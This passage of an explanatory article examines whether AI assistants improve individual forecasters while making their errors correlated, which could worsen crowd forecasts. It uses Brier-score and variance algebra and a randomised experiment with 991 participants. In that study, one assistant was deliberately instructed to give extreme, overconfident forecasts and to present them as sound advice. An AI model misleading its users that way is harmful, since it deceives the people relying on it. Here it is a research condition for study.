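# Do AI assistants make human forecasters more accurate or more alike?

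## How forecasts are made, scored and pooled, and where AI comes in

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence, usually when there are too few similar past cases for a statistical model. Intelligence analysts, public health officials, investors and hobbyists do it for questions such as whether a war will spread or a central bank will cut interest rates. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, forecasters have been able to ask a language model for facts, arguments or a number before making their own forecast. This may make each person's forecast more accurate. It may also lead many people to make the same mistakes, which matters because institutions often rely on a group's pooled forecast, and pooling works best when the members' mistakes differ. A group's forecasts can become more accurate and more alike at the same time.

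### Questions and scores

Nobody can check a forecast unless the question defines in advance what counts as a yes. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of a question from a US government forecasting tournament about whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish rebel leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Metaculus, a forecasting website founded in 2015, gives each question a closing date, after which nobody can enter a forecast, and a resolution date, when the answer should be known. It also sets resolution criteria, which it likens to a legal contract because two careful readers should agree on whether the event has happened. If reports conflict too much to settle the answer, Metaculus marks the question "ambiguous" and scores no one.

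*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the forecasting task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available before the forecaster answers. The condition on I matters particularly for AI because a language model whose training data includes the outcome can reproduce it, so its score on that question does not measure its forecasting skill.

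The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A single score means little, so researchers average over many questions. Answering 0.5 to every question earns 0.25. The Metaculus crowd forecast averaged 0.084 on the 568 questions that Spiro (2026) collected for *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

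This score has two versions. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, an account of two small contests among public health trainees in England, uses the simple one just described. The original version also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score on a yes/no question, so 0.09 becomes 0.18. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the best-known tournament team used the original. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check which version each study uses.

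The Brier score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the counterexample of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, with higher scores being better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect 0.58 from saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.70 from claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the same person would expect 0.21 from an honest 0.7 and 0.30 from claiming certainty.

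Even a proper score means little unless it is compared with other scores on the same questions. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

### Tournaments, superforecasters and markets

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts to see which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later studied whether anyone did better. He got the opportunity from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, which paid five university teams between 2011 and 2015 to compete at predicting hundreds of world events. The team with the best Brier score won.

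Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, describe how one team, the Good Judgment Project, won in all four years. It recruited thousands of volunteers and trained some of them in probabilistic reasoning. At the end of each year, it grouped the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams for the following year.

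Finishing in the top 2% is weak evidence of skill by itself, because among thousands of entrants some will rank that high by luck, and lucky people tend to fall back towards the average the next time. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. By then they were working alongside other superforecasters, which may explain some of this accuracy, but luck alone would not produce it.

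Metaculus also runs tournaments and lets anyone who registers forecast on its open questions. It pools forecasts by taking their median, giving more weight to recent ones. A prediction market pools beliefs through the price of a contract that traders buy and sell. The contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $0.60 implies a probability of about 60%. Kalshi and Polymarket work this way, with real money, while Metaculus users stake none. In the IARPA tournaments, the best polls of forecasters, combined by the best formulas, often matched or beat the markets. Traders see the current price before trading, whereas people who submit forecasts separately need not know what anyone else thinks.

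### Why a crowd forecast beats most of its members

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each forecast whether three events will happen by 1 July. The central bank cuts interest rates, the governing coalition does not collapse, and the dockworkers strike.

| Event | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Crowd forecast (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut (happens) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coalition collapses (does not happen) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
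| Dock strike (happens) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average Brier score | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Each of the three people makes one bad forecast, but on a different question. The median on each question is therefore one of the two sound forecasts, and it scores far better overall than any of the three people. (The mean would score 0.13, because a bad forecast still shifts it.) On any one question, at least one person does as well as the median, but nobody does so on all of them, so the median's advantage appears only over several questions.

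Real crowds show the same pattern less neatly. Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its crowd forecast placed in the 99.5th percentile of a large public contest in 2023 and in the 97.7th a year later, so a few individuals beat it. Mellers and colleagues report that in the Good Judgment Project's data, the gain from simple averaging came almost entirely from removing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Averaging cannot remove an error that everybody shares. Metaculus likewise says that individual biases balance out "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

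Forecasters can become more accurate by talking to each other. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of roughly 10 to 15, and the team members were more accurate in all four years. They shared news and challenged one another's reasons, which evidently helped their accuracy more than the loss of independence hurt it. Forecasters who consult an AI assistant might also give up some independence, and they might gain as much in return or less.

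### Three ways of using AI

The most familiar way to use AI in forecasting is to consult a chat assistant. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model they could consult while answering. Forecasters can ask such an assistant to fill a gap in their knowledge, criticise their reasoning or produce a complete forecast with reasons, and they can ask follow-up questions. They still decide the final number themselves. Two people who ask different questions may learn different facts, but if both just ask for a probability, they may well get nearly the same one, which Schoenegger and colleagues name as a danger for the crowd forecast.

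Other people see a ready-made AI probability without talking to an AI. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for instance, lists probabilities and reasoning from three AI companies' systems beside the probabilities of experts and the Metaculus community. Every reader sees the same figures, regardless of what they would have asked.

An AI forecaster produces a probability without human involvement. It is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides it through a long piece of research. Alexander asked one, built by the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it produced a forecast of 7% that cited 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because nobody will know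 the answer until 2040 and all three may have relied on the same published evidence.

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters roughly match the best humans on ordinary questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) and have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

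### Closer together, wrong together, herding and overreliance

People who worry that AI makes forecasters "alike" may mean any of four things. To illustrate the differences, we can imagine that Ana, Ben and Chloe each consult an AI assistant before answering.

Suppose the assistant gives each forecaster the information they were missing. Ana learns that the bank's governor has hinted at a cut, Ben that a small party has promised the coalition its votes, and Chloe that the dockworkers have already voted to strike. All three now answer 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 on the three questions, so the spread of their forecasts falls to zero. Their forecasts became more alike because each person's became more accurate, with individual scores improving from 0.19 to 0.04. The crowd forecast still scores 0.04, so the loss of variety did not make it less accurate.

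Now suppose the assistant helps just as well on the coalition and the strike but relies on an out-of-date inflation report for the rate cut. Ben and Chloe lower their forecasts of the cut to 0.3, and Ana keeps hers at 0.3. The spread is again zero. Each person scores 0.19, the same as without help, but the crowd forecast's score worsens from 0.04 to 0.19. Their errors have become correlated, since all three now miss on the same question and in the same direction. A researcher who measured only the spread could not tell this case from the one in which the assistant helped on all three questions, and one who measured only individual accuracy would conclude that the assistant had made no difference. Errors can also become correlated without any change in the spread. If the bad report had led all three to take 0.2 off their original forecasts of the cut, they would be as far apart as before and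 all further from the truth.

To measure error correlation, Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast to get a signed error, then checks whether two forecasters' signed errors rise and fall together across questions. Because both errors are measured against the same outcome, two people who answer 0.5 to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if they have never communicated. The correlation also doesn't measure how large the errors are. In the happy case above, the three people's remaining errors are perfectly correlated but do little harm because they are small.

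Herding is when forecasters move toward other people's forecasts by more than those forecasts are worth as evidence. Say that Ben, at 0.8 on the rate cut, has read the bank's minutes closely, then hears that most of his colleagues are near 0.4 and drops to 0.45 so as not to stand out. Some movement would be reasonable, since his colleagues may know something, but the rest is herding. Ben and Chloe weren't herding when they both came down to 0.3 after separate conversations with the assistant, because neither had seen the other's forecast.

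A person can rely too much on an assistant even when nobody else is forecasting. Ben did so if he had good grounds for 0.8 but took the assistant's 0.3 when a quick look at the date of the inflation report would have exposed the problem. To show this in an experiment, researchers need some idea of what Ben would have forecast unaided, and the simplest way to get it is to record a forecast before he sees the advice.

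In real data, it is hard to tell whether forecasters are moving towards AI answers because of AI influence or because both are getting closer to the truth. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and asked three later language models to forecast them. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the crowd forecasts had tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), as they might if forecasters were using AI. But the crowd was also moving towards what eventually happened, and the models' answers often lay in that direction too. Once Spiro allowed for the movement towards the truth, the remaining movement towards the models' answers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test was weak, with only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered only the first few months after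 the launch. The result suggests that forecasts can move towards AI answers without AI influence, but it is weaker evidence that AI had no influence on these forecasts.

Researchers and forecasters have reached four conclusions about AI help. Some hold that people forecast more accurately with an assistant than alone. Others hold that assistants make forecasters more alike, so their errors stop cancelling out and the crowd forecast becomes less accurate. A third group thinks the effect depends on the forecaster, especially on their skill and readiness to question the advice. And some now argue that the human adds little, since an AI forecaster working alone does about as well as a person who consults one.

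## Why a group of better forecasters can make a worse crowd

When Ana, Ben and Chloe all acted on the same out-of-date inflation report, their crowd forecast became less accurate but their individual accuracy stayed the same. A crowd forecast can also become less accurate when the group's members become more accurate on average. A little algebra shows when this happens, and why help that improves the crowd forecast of three people can make that of a hundred less accurate.

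### Crowd error equals average error minus spread

Suppose k people forecast an event, and person i gives it a probability of pᵢ. Let o be the outcome (1 or 0) and c the mean of the forecasts, which serves here as the crowd forecast. Each person's error is the gap between the person and the crowd plus the gap between the crowd and the outcome:

pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − c) + (c − o)

Squaring both sides gives:

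(pᵢ − o)² = (pᵢ − c)² + 2(pᵢ − c)(c − o) + (c − o)²

Now average this over all k people. The middle term disappears, because the forecasts above the mean and those below it balance exactly. Rearranging what is left gives:

crowd error = average individual error − spread

Spread here means the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. The table shows the formula applied to three people's forecasts of an event that happens.

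| Forecasts | Average individual error | Spread | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 (no help) | 0.187 | 0.027 | 0.160 |
| All move to 0.58 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 |
| All move to 0.7 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

If an assistant persuades all three forecasters to answer 0.58, the average individual error falls by about 0.01, but the spread falls by 0.027, so the crowd error rises by 0.016. Help makes the crowd forecast worse whenever it reduces the spread by more than it reduces the average individual error. If the assistant brings everyone to 0.7 instead, the spread also disappears, but the individual forecasts improve enough that the crowd forecast improves too.

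In this example, only a shared answer between about 0.57 and 0.60 would improve the individuals and harm the crowd. The range is wider when people disagree more to begin with. If their forecasts were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, it would run from about 0.48 to 0.60. The individuals also improve only on average, since the person who moved from 0.8 to 0.58 did much worse than before.

Krogh and Vedelsby derived this result for committees of neural networks in the mid-1990s, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They called the spread "ambiguity" and remarked that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They also pointed out that the spread can be calculated without knowing the right answers. A forecasting platform can likewise see at once that its users' forecasts have moved closer together, but it has to wait for the questions to resolve to learn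 whether they have become more accurate. Because the crowd error cannot be negative, the average error must be at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore guarantees a large average error, but forecasts that agree closely may be accurate or inaccurate.

The political scientist Scott Page named the result the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) illustrates it with seven analysts' predictions of the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen players in the 2005 draft. The analysts' squared errors averaged 137.3 and the spread of their predictions was 102.9, which leaves a crowd error of 34.4. The best single analyst had a squared error of 75.

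The theorem guarantees that the mean forecast's error is no larger than the average individual error, but not that the mean beats most individuals. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied decades of economists' forecasts from a quarterly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In one case, about 85% of the 39 economists beat the mean. The theorem still held because four economists with wildly wrong estimates had inflated the average error.

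### Why large crowds lose more from correlated errors

The first formula describes one set of forecasts after the outcome is known. The second gives the expected error of a crowd of a given size. Suppose k people estimate a quantity such as next year's inflation rate, and nobody tends to guess too high or too low. Each person's error has variance v (its average squared size), and any two people's errors have correlation r.

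The error of the mean is the sum of the k errors divided by k. Squaring that sum produces k terms in which a person's error is multiplied by itself, each worth v on average. It also produces k(k − 1) terms in which one person's error is multiplied by another's, each worth rv on average. Dividing by k² gives:

error variance of the mean = v(r + (1 − r)/k)

This expands to vr + v(1 − r)/k. The term vr is the error that people share, and pooling does not reduce it. The remaining error, v(1 − r), is specific to each person, and pooling divides it by k.

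In this example, unaided forecasters have v = 1 and r = 0.2, and an assistant cuts v to 0.6 but raises r to 0.6. The 0.2 is within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for people, but the figures for the assistant are invented. The table shows the resulting error variance of the mean.

| Group size | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.467 | 0.440 |
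| 10 | 0.280 | 0.384 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| Unlimited | 0.200 | 0.360 |

The assistant makes every individual much more accurate, and a group of three still gains slightly, but a crowd of four or more does worse with help than without it. This happens because the assistant cuts private error from 0.8 to 0.24 but raises shared error from 0.2 to 0.36. In a crowd of 100, pooling had already reduced private error to 0.008, so the assistant could remove almost nothing more, and pooling does not reduce the shared error it adds. An assistant that mainly removes noise would therefore help someone forecasting alone a lot and a large crowd very little.

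In a very large crowd, the crowd's error depends only on v times r, so an assistant helps if it lowers that product. An assistant that cuts v from 1 to 0.6 can raise r from 0.2 to 0.33 before it makes the crowd less accurate, and one that halves v can double r. If r does not change, any reduction in v helps a crowd of any size.

Another way to express the damage from correlation is the effective number of forecasters:

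effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number is how many people with uncorrelated errors, each as accurate as the real members, would produce an equally accurate mean. A crowd of 100 is equivalent to 4.8 such people when r = 0.2, and to 1.7 when r = 0.6. Adding more people to either crowd would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. By the same formula, the three AI models in Spiro's study, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.77, would be equivalent to about 1.2 models with uncorrelated errors.

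The effective number measures how much a group gains from pooling, not how accurate the group is. The crowd's error variance is v, the error variance of an individual forecaster, divided by the effective number, so a crowd worth 1.7 excellent forecasters can be more accurate than one worth 4.8 poor ones.

### A bias that everyone shares

So far nobody has tended to guess too high or too low. If everyone's estimates are too high by the same amount b, the expected squared error of the mean becomes:

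b² + v(r + (1 − r)/k)

The extra term is the same for a crowd of any size. Suppose an assistant cuts v from 1 to 0.6 and leaves r at 0.2, but gives all its users a bias of 0.5. Each person's expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.85, but the expected squared error of a crowd of 100 rises from 0.208 to 0.375. A researcher could not detect this bias from the correlation between errors or from their spread, because adding the same constant to everyone's errors changes neither.

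Shared errors seem to be normal among professional economists. Reia and Fontanari examined 8,650 sets of survey forecasts covering ten economic indicators. In 85% of the sets, the mean was further from the truth than independent, unbiased errors could plausibly explain. The test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a surprise that everyone missed in a particular quarter, but either one makes that quarter's crowd forecast less accurate in the same way.

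Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias and no correlation. The simulated crowds beat most of their members in 99.8% of cases, compared with 66.8% for the real crowds.

### What changes with the median

Neither formula holds exactly when the crowd forecast is the median, which can even do worse than the average member. If two people forecast 0.5, a third forecasts 0.8 and the event happens, the average individual error is 0.18. The mean forecast of 0.6 has an error of 0.16, but the median of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. The median did much better than the mean for Ana, Ben and Chloe, so which is better depends on the crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) pooled forecasts from 15 language models, and the mean had a lower Brier score than the median (0.313 against 0.343).

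The median, like the mean, does not remove an error that everyone shares. With bell-shaped errors, the median forecast of the table's crowd of 100 would have an error variance of about 0.213 without AI help and 0.364 with it, almost the same as for the mean.

The median reduces the influence of a minority. Spiro notes that if only a few Metaculus users copied a language model, the site's crowd forecast might not move detectably. Anyone who studies only that forecast could therefore miss the copying. But once more than half the group gives the same answer, that answer is the median, whatever everyone else says. The mean would still depend partly on the other answers.

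### What the formulas assume

Both results depend on squared error. Under other penalties, the subtraction no longer holds exactly. But the mean forecast still does at least as well as the average member if the penalty grows at a steady or increasing rate as errors get larger.

The variance formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people has the same correlation. Real groups are more uneven, which can matter a good deal. Suppose half of the 100 people in the table consult one assistant and half another. Their errors are correlated at 0.6 within each half, but only at the original 0.2 between the halves. The average correlation is then about 0.4, and the error variance of the mean is 0.242. That is higher than the 0.208 without help, but much lower than the 0.362 with a single assistant. The benefit of using two assistants would be smaller if they tended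 to make the same mistakes.

A simple average gives everyone equal weight, which wastes information if some forecasters are known to be better than others. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show that a simple average can have a larger expected error than an individual drawn from the crowd if the draw favours some people, such as the more skilled. They also show that there is always a rule for combining the judgments, fixed in advance, that has a smaller expected error than the individual.

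For yes/no events, forecasters' errors are correlated partly because everyone is scored against the same outcome, as with the two people who always answer 0.5. Even perfect forecasters share this unavoidable error, which makes the effective number look too low. Comparing forecasts on the same questions with and without help largely avoids the problem, because the unavoidable error is the same in both cases.

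### Does diversity have any value apart from accuracy?

Page concludes from the Diversity Prediction Theorem that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" and calls this a mathematical fact. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that average error and spread both come from the same forecasts, so changing one will usually change the other. In one of Romaniega's examples, the spread of two estimates more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, but the crowd error grows about fortyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.1056. Because the crowd error can never exceed the average individual error, a large enough gain in individual accuracy is guaranteed to improve the crowd, which is not true of any increase in spread. Romaniega acknowledges that Page has elsewhere warned against picking a group simply for the greatest diversity.

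The economists' forecasts support the objection up to a point. Reia and Fontanari found that when the economists disagreed more about the size of the US economy, their mean forecast tended to be further off, with a correlation of 0.31 for the current quarter and 0.14 for a year ahead. This is good evidence against treating disagreement as a sign of an accurate crowd, but much weaker evidence that making the same economists more alike would have helped. Some quarters are harder to predict, which increases both disagreement and error. The simulated forecasters showed an even stronger correlation, although their errors were independent by design.

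Another theorem often cited in this argument concerns teams that search for the best solution to a problem, with each member improving on what the others have found. Hong and Page (2004) present it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Randomly chosen teams beat teams of the best individual performers, which Hong and Page attribute to the best performers being too similar. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, since it compares a group containing every kind of problem solver with copies of the single best one. Thompson also reran the accompanying simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more mildly that diversity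 may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when. In any case, building on one another's solutions is quite different from averaging separate forecasts.

The variance formula supports the critics' point about spread. If each of the 100 unaided forecasters in the table added independent random noise with a variance of 1 to their estimate, individual error variance would double to 2, the correlation between errors would halve to 0.1, and the effective number of forecasters would rise from 4.8 to 9.2. The crowd would look far more diverse, but its error variance would rise slightly, from 0.208 to 0.218, because the noise would not reduce the shared error.

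Lower correlation helps if individual accuracy stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby recommend increasing disagreement only where it does not make the individual networks worse. To test the trade-off, they trained five networks on 200 examples but withheld a different 40 from each to increase disagreement. The committee was about as accurate as when they withheld nothing, and in other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes made it more accurate and sometimes less. Douven cites a recent study of people in which groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, even after allowing for their members' individual accuracy.

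## The view that AI assistants make forecasters more accurate

Supporters of AI assistants expect them to make individual forecasters much more accurate, and a large enough gain can outweigh shared mistakes. Good Judgment argues for "Superforecasters plus AI" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, but the company sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in that answer. Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Schoenegger and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, ran in November 2023 and published in 2025.

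### An experiment with good and bad advice

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers find people for paid studies. Participants forecast six numbers that would be known at the end of December, more than five weeks later. The questions covered an index of US transport shares, migrant arrivals in Europe by sea, the Bitcoin network's computing power, commercial flights, newly posted AI papers and the dollar's value in roubles. Participants could enter any number. No assistant could have memorised the answers, because nobody knew them yet.

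The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chat assistants that looked the same. The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, told to reason like a superforecaster by starting from how often similar things have happened (the base rate), adjusting for current circumstances, and giving a number with a range. The bad assistant was the same model told to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, express no uncertainty, and present all this as sound advice. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model told not to give forecasts. Everyone had to send at least one message and could then use the assistant as much as they liked.

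The errors were in different units, such as people, flights and roubles. To put them on one scale, the researchers took the absolute difference between each forecast and the true figure, limited the most extreme differences, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score, but the two measures are not comparable.

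The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the bad one, reductions of 24% and 28%. The 95% confidence intervals for the absolute reductions were 0.14 to 0.28 and 0.17 to 0.32, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

The table gives the average error on each question. The last two columns show each assistant's error when the researchers gave it only the question, with no human involved.

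| Question | Control group | Good assistant's users | Bad assistant's users | Good assistant alone | Bad assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 6% too low | 13% too high |
| Migrant arrivals by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 20% too high | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin computing power | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 49% too low | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 4% too low | 46% too high |
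| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 55% too low | 322% too high |
| Dollar in roubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 15% too low | 70% too high |

The Bitcoin question asked for the network's "hash rate", a measure of computing speed. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many participants confused this with the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is a far smaller number. The bad assistant's users gave a median answer about 100,000 times higher than the other groups did, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 in the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant (a 41% reduction) and 0.47 with the bad one (a 29% reduction), and the difference between the two assistants was statistically significant.

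More and less skilled participants gained about equally. This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because the researchers judged skill from three short questions, on which participants gave their own probability and guessed the group's average. In the control group, the half classed as more skilled was only slightly more accurate on the main questions (by 0.06), and chance could easily explain that gap. If the measure barely separated good forecasters from poor ones, it could hardly show whether the assistants helped one group more than the other.

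### Why even a bad assistant helped

The bad assistant's own forecasts were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions, yet its users were more accurate than the good assistant's users on three of them. Copying better numbers cannot explain those three results. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing figures and uncertainty with a capable model may have helped by making people think harder. But the control group's model was weaker and was instructed not to forecast, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a more capable model from the benefit of seeing a forecast or of thinking the question through. Xu and colleagues also conclude that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain.

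A simpler possibility is that people can learn roughly how large the answer should be from even a poor forecast. Someone with no idea how many AI papers appear in a month might guess 500 or a million. An assistant whose figure is four times too high would save that person from a much larger error. Schoenegger and colleagues' plots support this explanation, since most of the bad assistant's advantage came from its users giving fewer answers extreme enough to hit the trimming limit. The flights question also fits, because the bad assistant's users had an average error of only 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group, even though the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high. Some people in the control group must have been wrong by far more than 46%.

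An assistant can lower the average error by improving the most extreme guesses, even if it makes most people's forecasts worse. Suppose the true number of papers is 10,000, and Ana answers 9,000, Ben 12,000 and Chloe 100,000. Their errors are 1,000, 2,000 and 90,000, an average of 31,000. If a bad assistant persuades all three to answer 30,000, the average error falls by about a third, to 20,000. But Ana and Ben are now much further from the truth, and the error of the median forecast has risen from 2,000 to 20,000.

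If this is the main reason the assistants helped, people should gain less on yes/no questions, where no probability can be wrong by a factor of 100,000. They should also gain less when they already know the rough size of the answer, as an economist forecasting inflation would.

### What happened to the crowd forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to draw people towards similar answers and so make the crowd forecast less accurate. To test this, they calculated a median for each question in each group and averaged the medians. The table shows the results alongside the average individual errors.

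| Measure | Control group | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd test, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average individual error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd test, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the bad assistant's group had the most accurate combined forecast, and the good assistant's group was about as accurate as the control group. Without the Bitcoin question, the bad assistant's group had clearly the least accurate combined forecast, even though its members were individually more accurate on average than those in the control group. This looks like a case in which help makes individual forecasters more accurate but their combined forecast less accurate.

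However, the test probably did not measure crowd accuracy, which is the error of the median forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues call it a test of "median forecasts", but say they took the median of each "dependent variable", which in their study is a person's error. By that description, the figures are medians of individual errors, which can be quite different from the error of the median forecast.

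Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people answer 70, 100 and 130. Their median forecast is right, but their errors are 30, 0 and 30, so their median error is 30. Three other people answer 120, 125 and 130. Their median forecast is off by 25, and their median error is also 25. The second group has the lower median error, but its median forecast is much worse because its members all err in the same direction, which is the problem the test was meant to detect.

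The crowd's error can't be larger than the median error. If the median forecast is too high by 10, at least half the group is too high by 10 or more, so the median error is at least 10. The two errors are equal when everyone errs on the same side, but the crowd's error can be much smaller when people err on both sides. On the five questions other than Bitcoin, the control group's crowd error was therefore at most 0.15. The bad assistant's own forecasts were too high on every question, so its users probably erred mostly on the high side, and their crowd error may have been close to its maximum of 0.28. The bad assistant therefore probably did make the crowd forecast worse on those five questions.

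These figures don't show whether the good assistant made the crowd's forecast more accurate. Its users' ceiling of 0.11 is lower than the control group's 0.15, but the assistant's own forecasts were too low on four of the five questions, which may have led its users to err in the same direction. If the control group's errors fell on both sides and partly cancelled out, that group's crowd forecast could have been the more accurate of the two.

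The median errors also fit the idea that the bad assistant mainly prevented wild guesses. Without the Bitcoin question, its users had a higher median error than the control group (0.28 against 0.15) but a lower average error (0.47 against 0.67), because the worst forecasts were much less wrong.

Schoenegger and colleagues describe themselves as "largely agnostic" about the effect on crowds, but also count their results as evidence against the worry that AI assistants make forecasts too similar. The first position is easier to defend, because they did not measure the correlation between participants' errors. In one of their figures, the sizes of people's errors varied less with either assistant than in the control group on all six questions, which may be a sign that people became more alike. But two people can have errors of the same size in opposite directions, so this does not show that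 their errors became correlated. According to Spiro, research on the forecasting ability of language models has likewise focused on accuracy and neglected correlated errors.

### How much the experiment can show

The experiment's strengths are random assignment, which makes it unlikely that the assistants' users were simply better forecasters, and a plan of analysis published in advance. Its most important weakness is that every participant had an AI assistant. The researchers wanted the control group, too, to have to open a chat window and think about the questions. They acknowledge that people might have done better with no AI at all, but consider this unlikely, and the control model gave no forecasts, so it had little chance to mislead anyone about the numbers. But the 24% and 28% measure the advantage over a weak assistant, and the advantage over working unaided could be larger or smaller.

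The experiment also had only six questions, all asked on the same day. With 991 participants, the averages are precise for those six, but six other questions might have given a different result. Removing one question raised the good assistant's gain from 24% to 41% and changed which assistant did better.

The researchers excluded the Bitcoin question after seeing the results. Their reason was sensible, since people who mistake a computing speed for a price are not really answering the question. But other questions may have confused people in less obvious ways, and nobody examines those as closely when the results look reasonable. The researchers rightly present the five-question results as exploratory.

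They also changed their rule for extreme answers. They had planned to trim only the control group's errors, but on some questions the untrimmed averages then differed between groups by a factor of up to 1,000, so they trimmed all three groups. This was fairer, because trimming only the control group would have made it look better than the others. The large differences also confirm how much the averages depend on a few extreme answers. An earlier version of the analysis, which Schoenegger and colleagues released in February 2024, has average errors of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.60, but almost the same percentage gains. The individual result therefore holds under at least some changes in how the data are processed.

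After assigning 1,152 people to groups, the researchers excluded 161 who failed an attention check or did not use their assistant. If the people who ignored a good assistant differed from those who ignored a weak one, the remaining groups would not be fully comparable.

GPT-4-Turbo is now far behind newer models. In an earlier tournament, its predecessor GPT-4 was less accurate than the human crowd and not significantly better than answering 50% to every question. AI models now roughly match superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Today's assistants can also search the web, whereas the GPT-4-Turbo used in the experiment had no internet access and knew nothing after April 2023. A current assistant would probably help individuals more. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the gains to grow as models improved, though they warned that, as in chess, the human contribution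 might eventually stop mattering. A better assistant could make the crowd either more or less accurate. It would make fewer mistakes, but people would have more reason to accept its answers, so more of them would share the mistakes that remained.

### When Italy lost ChatGPT

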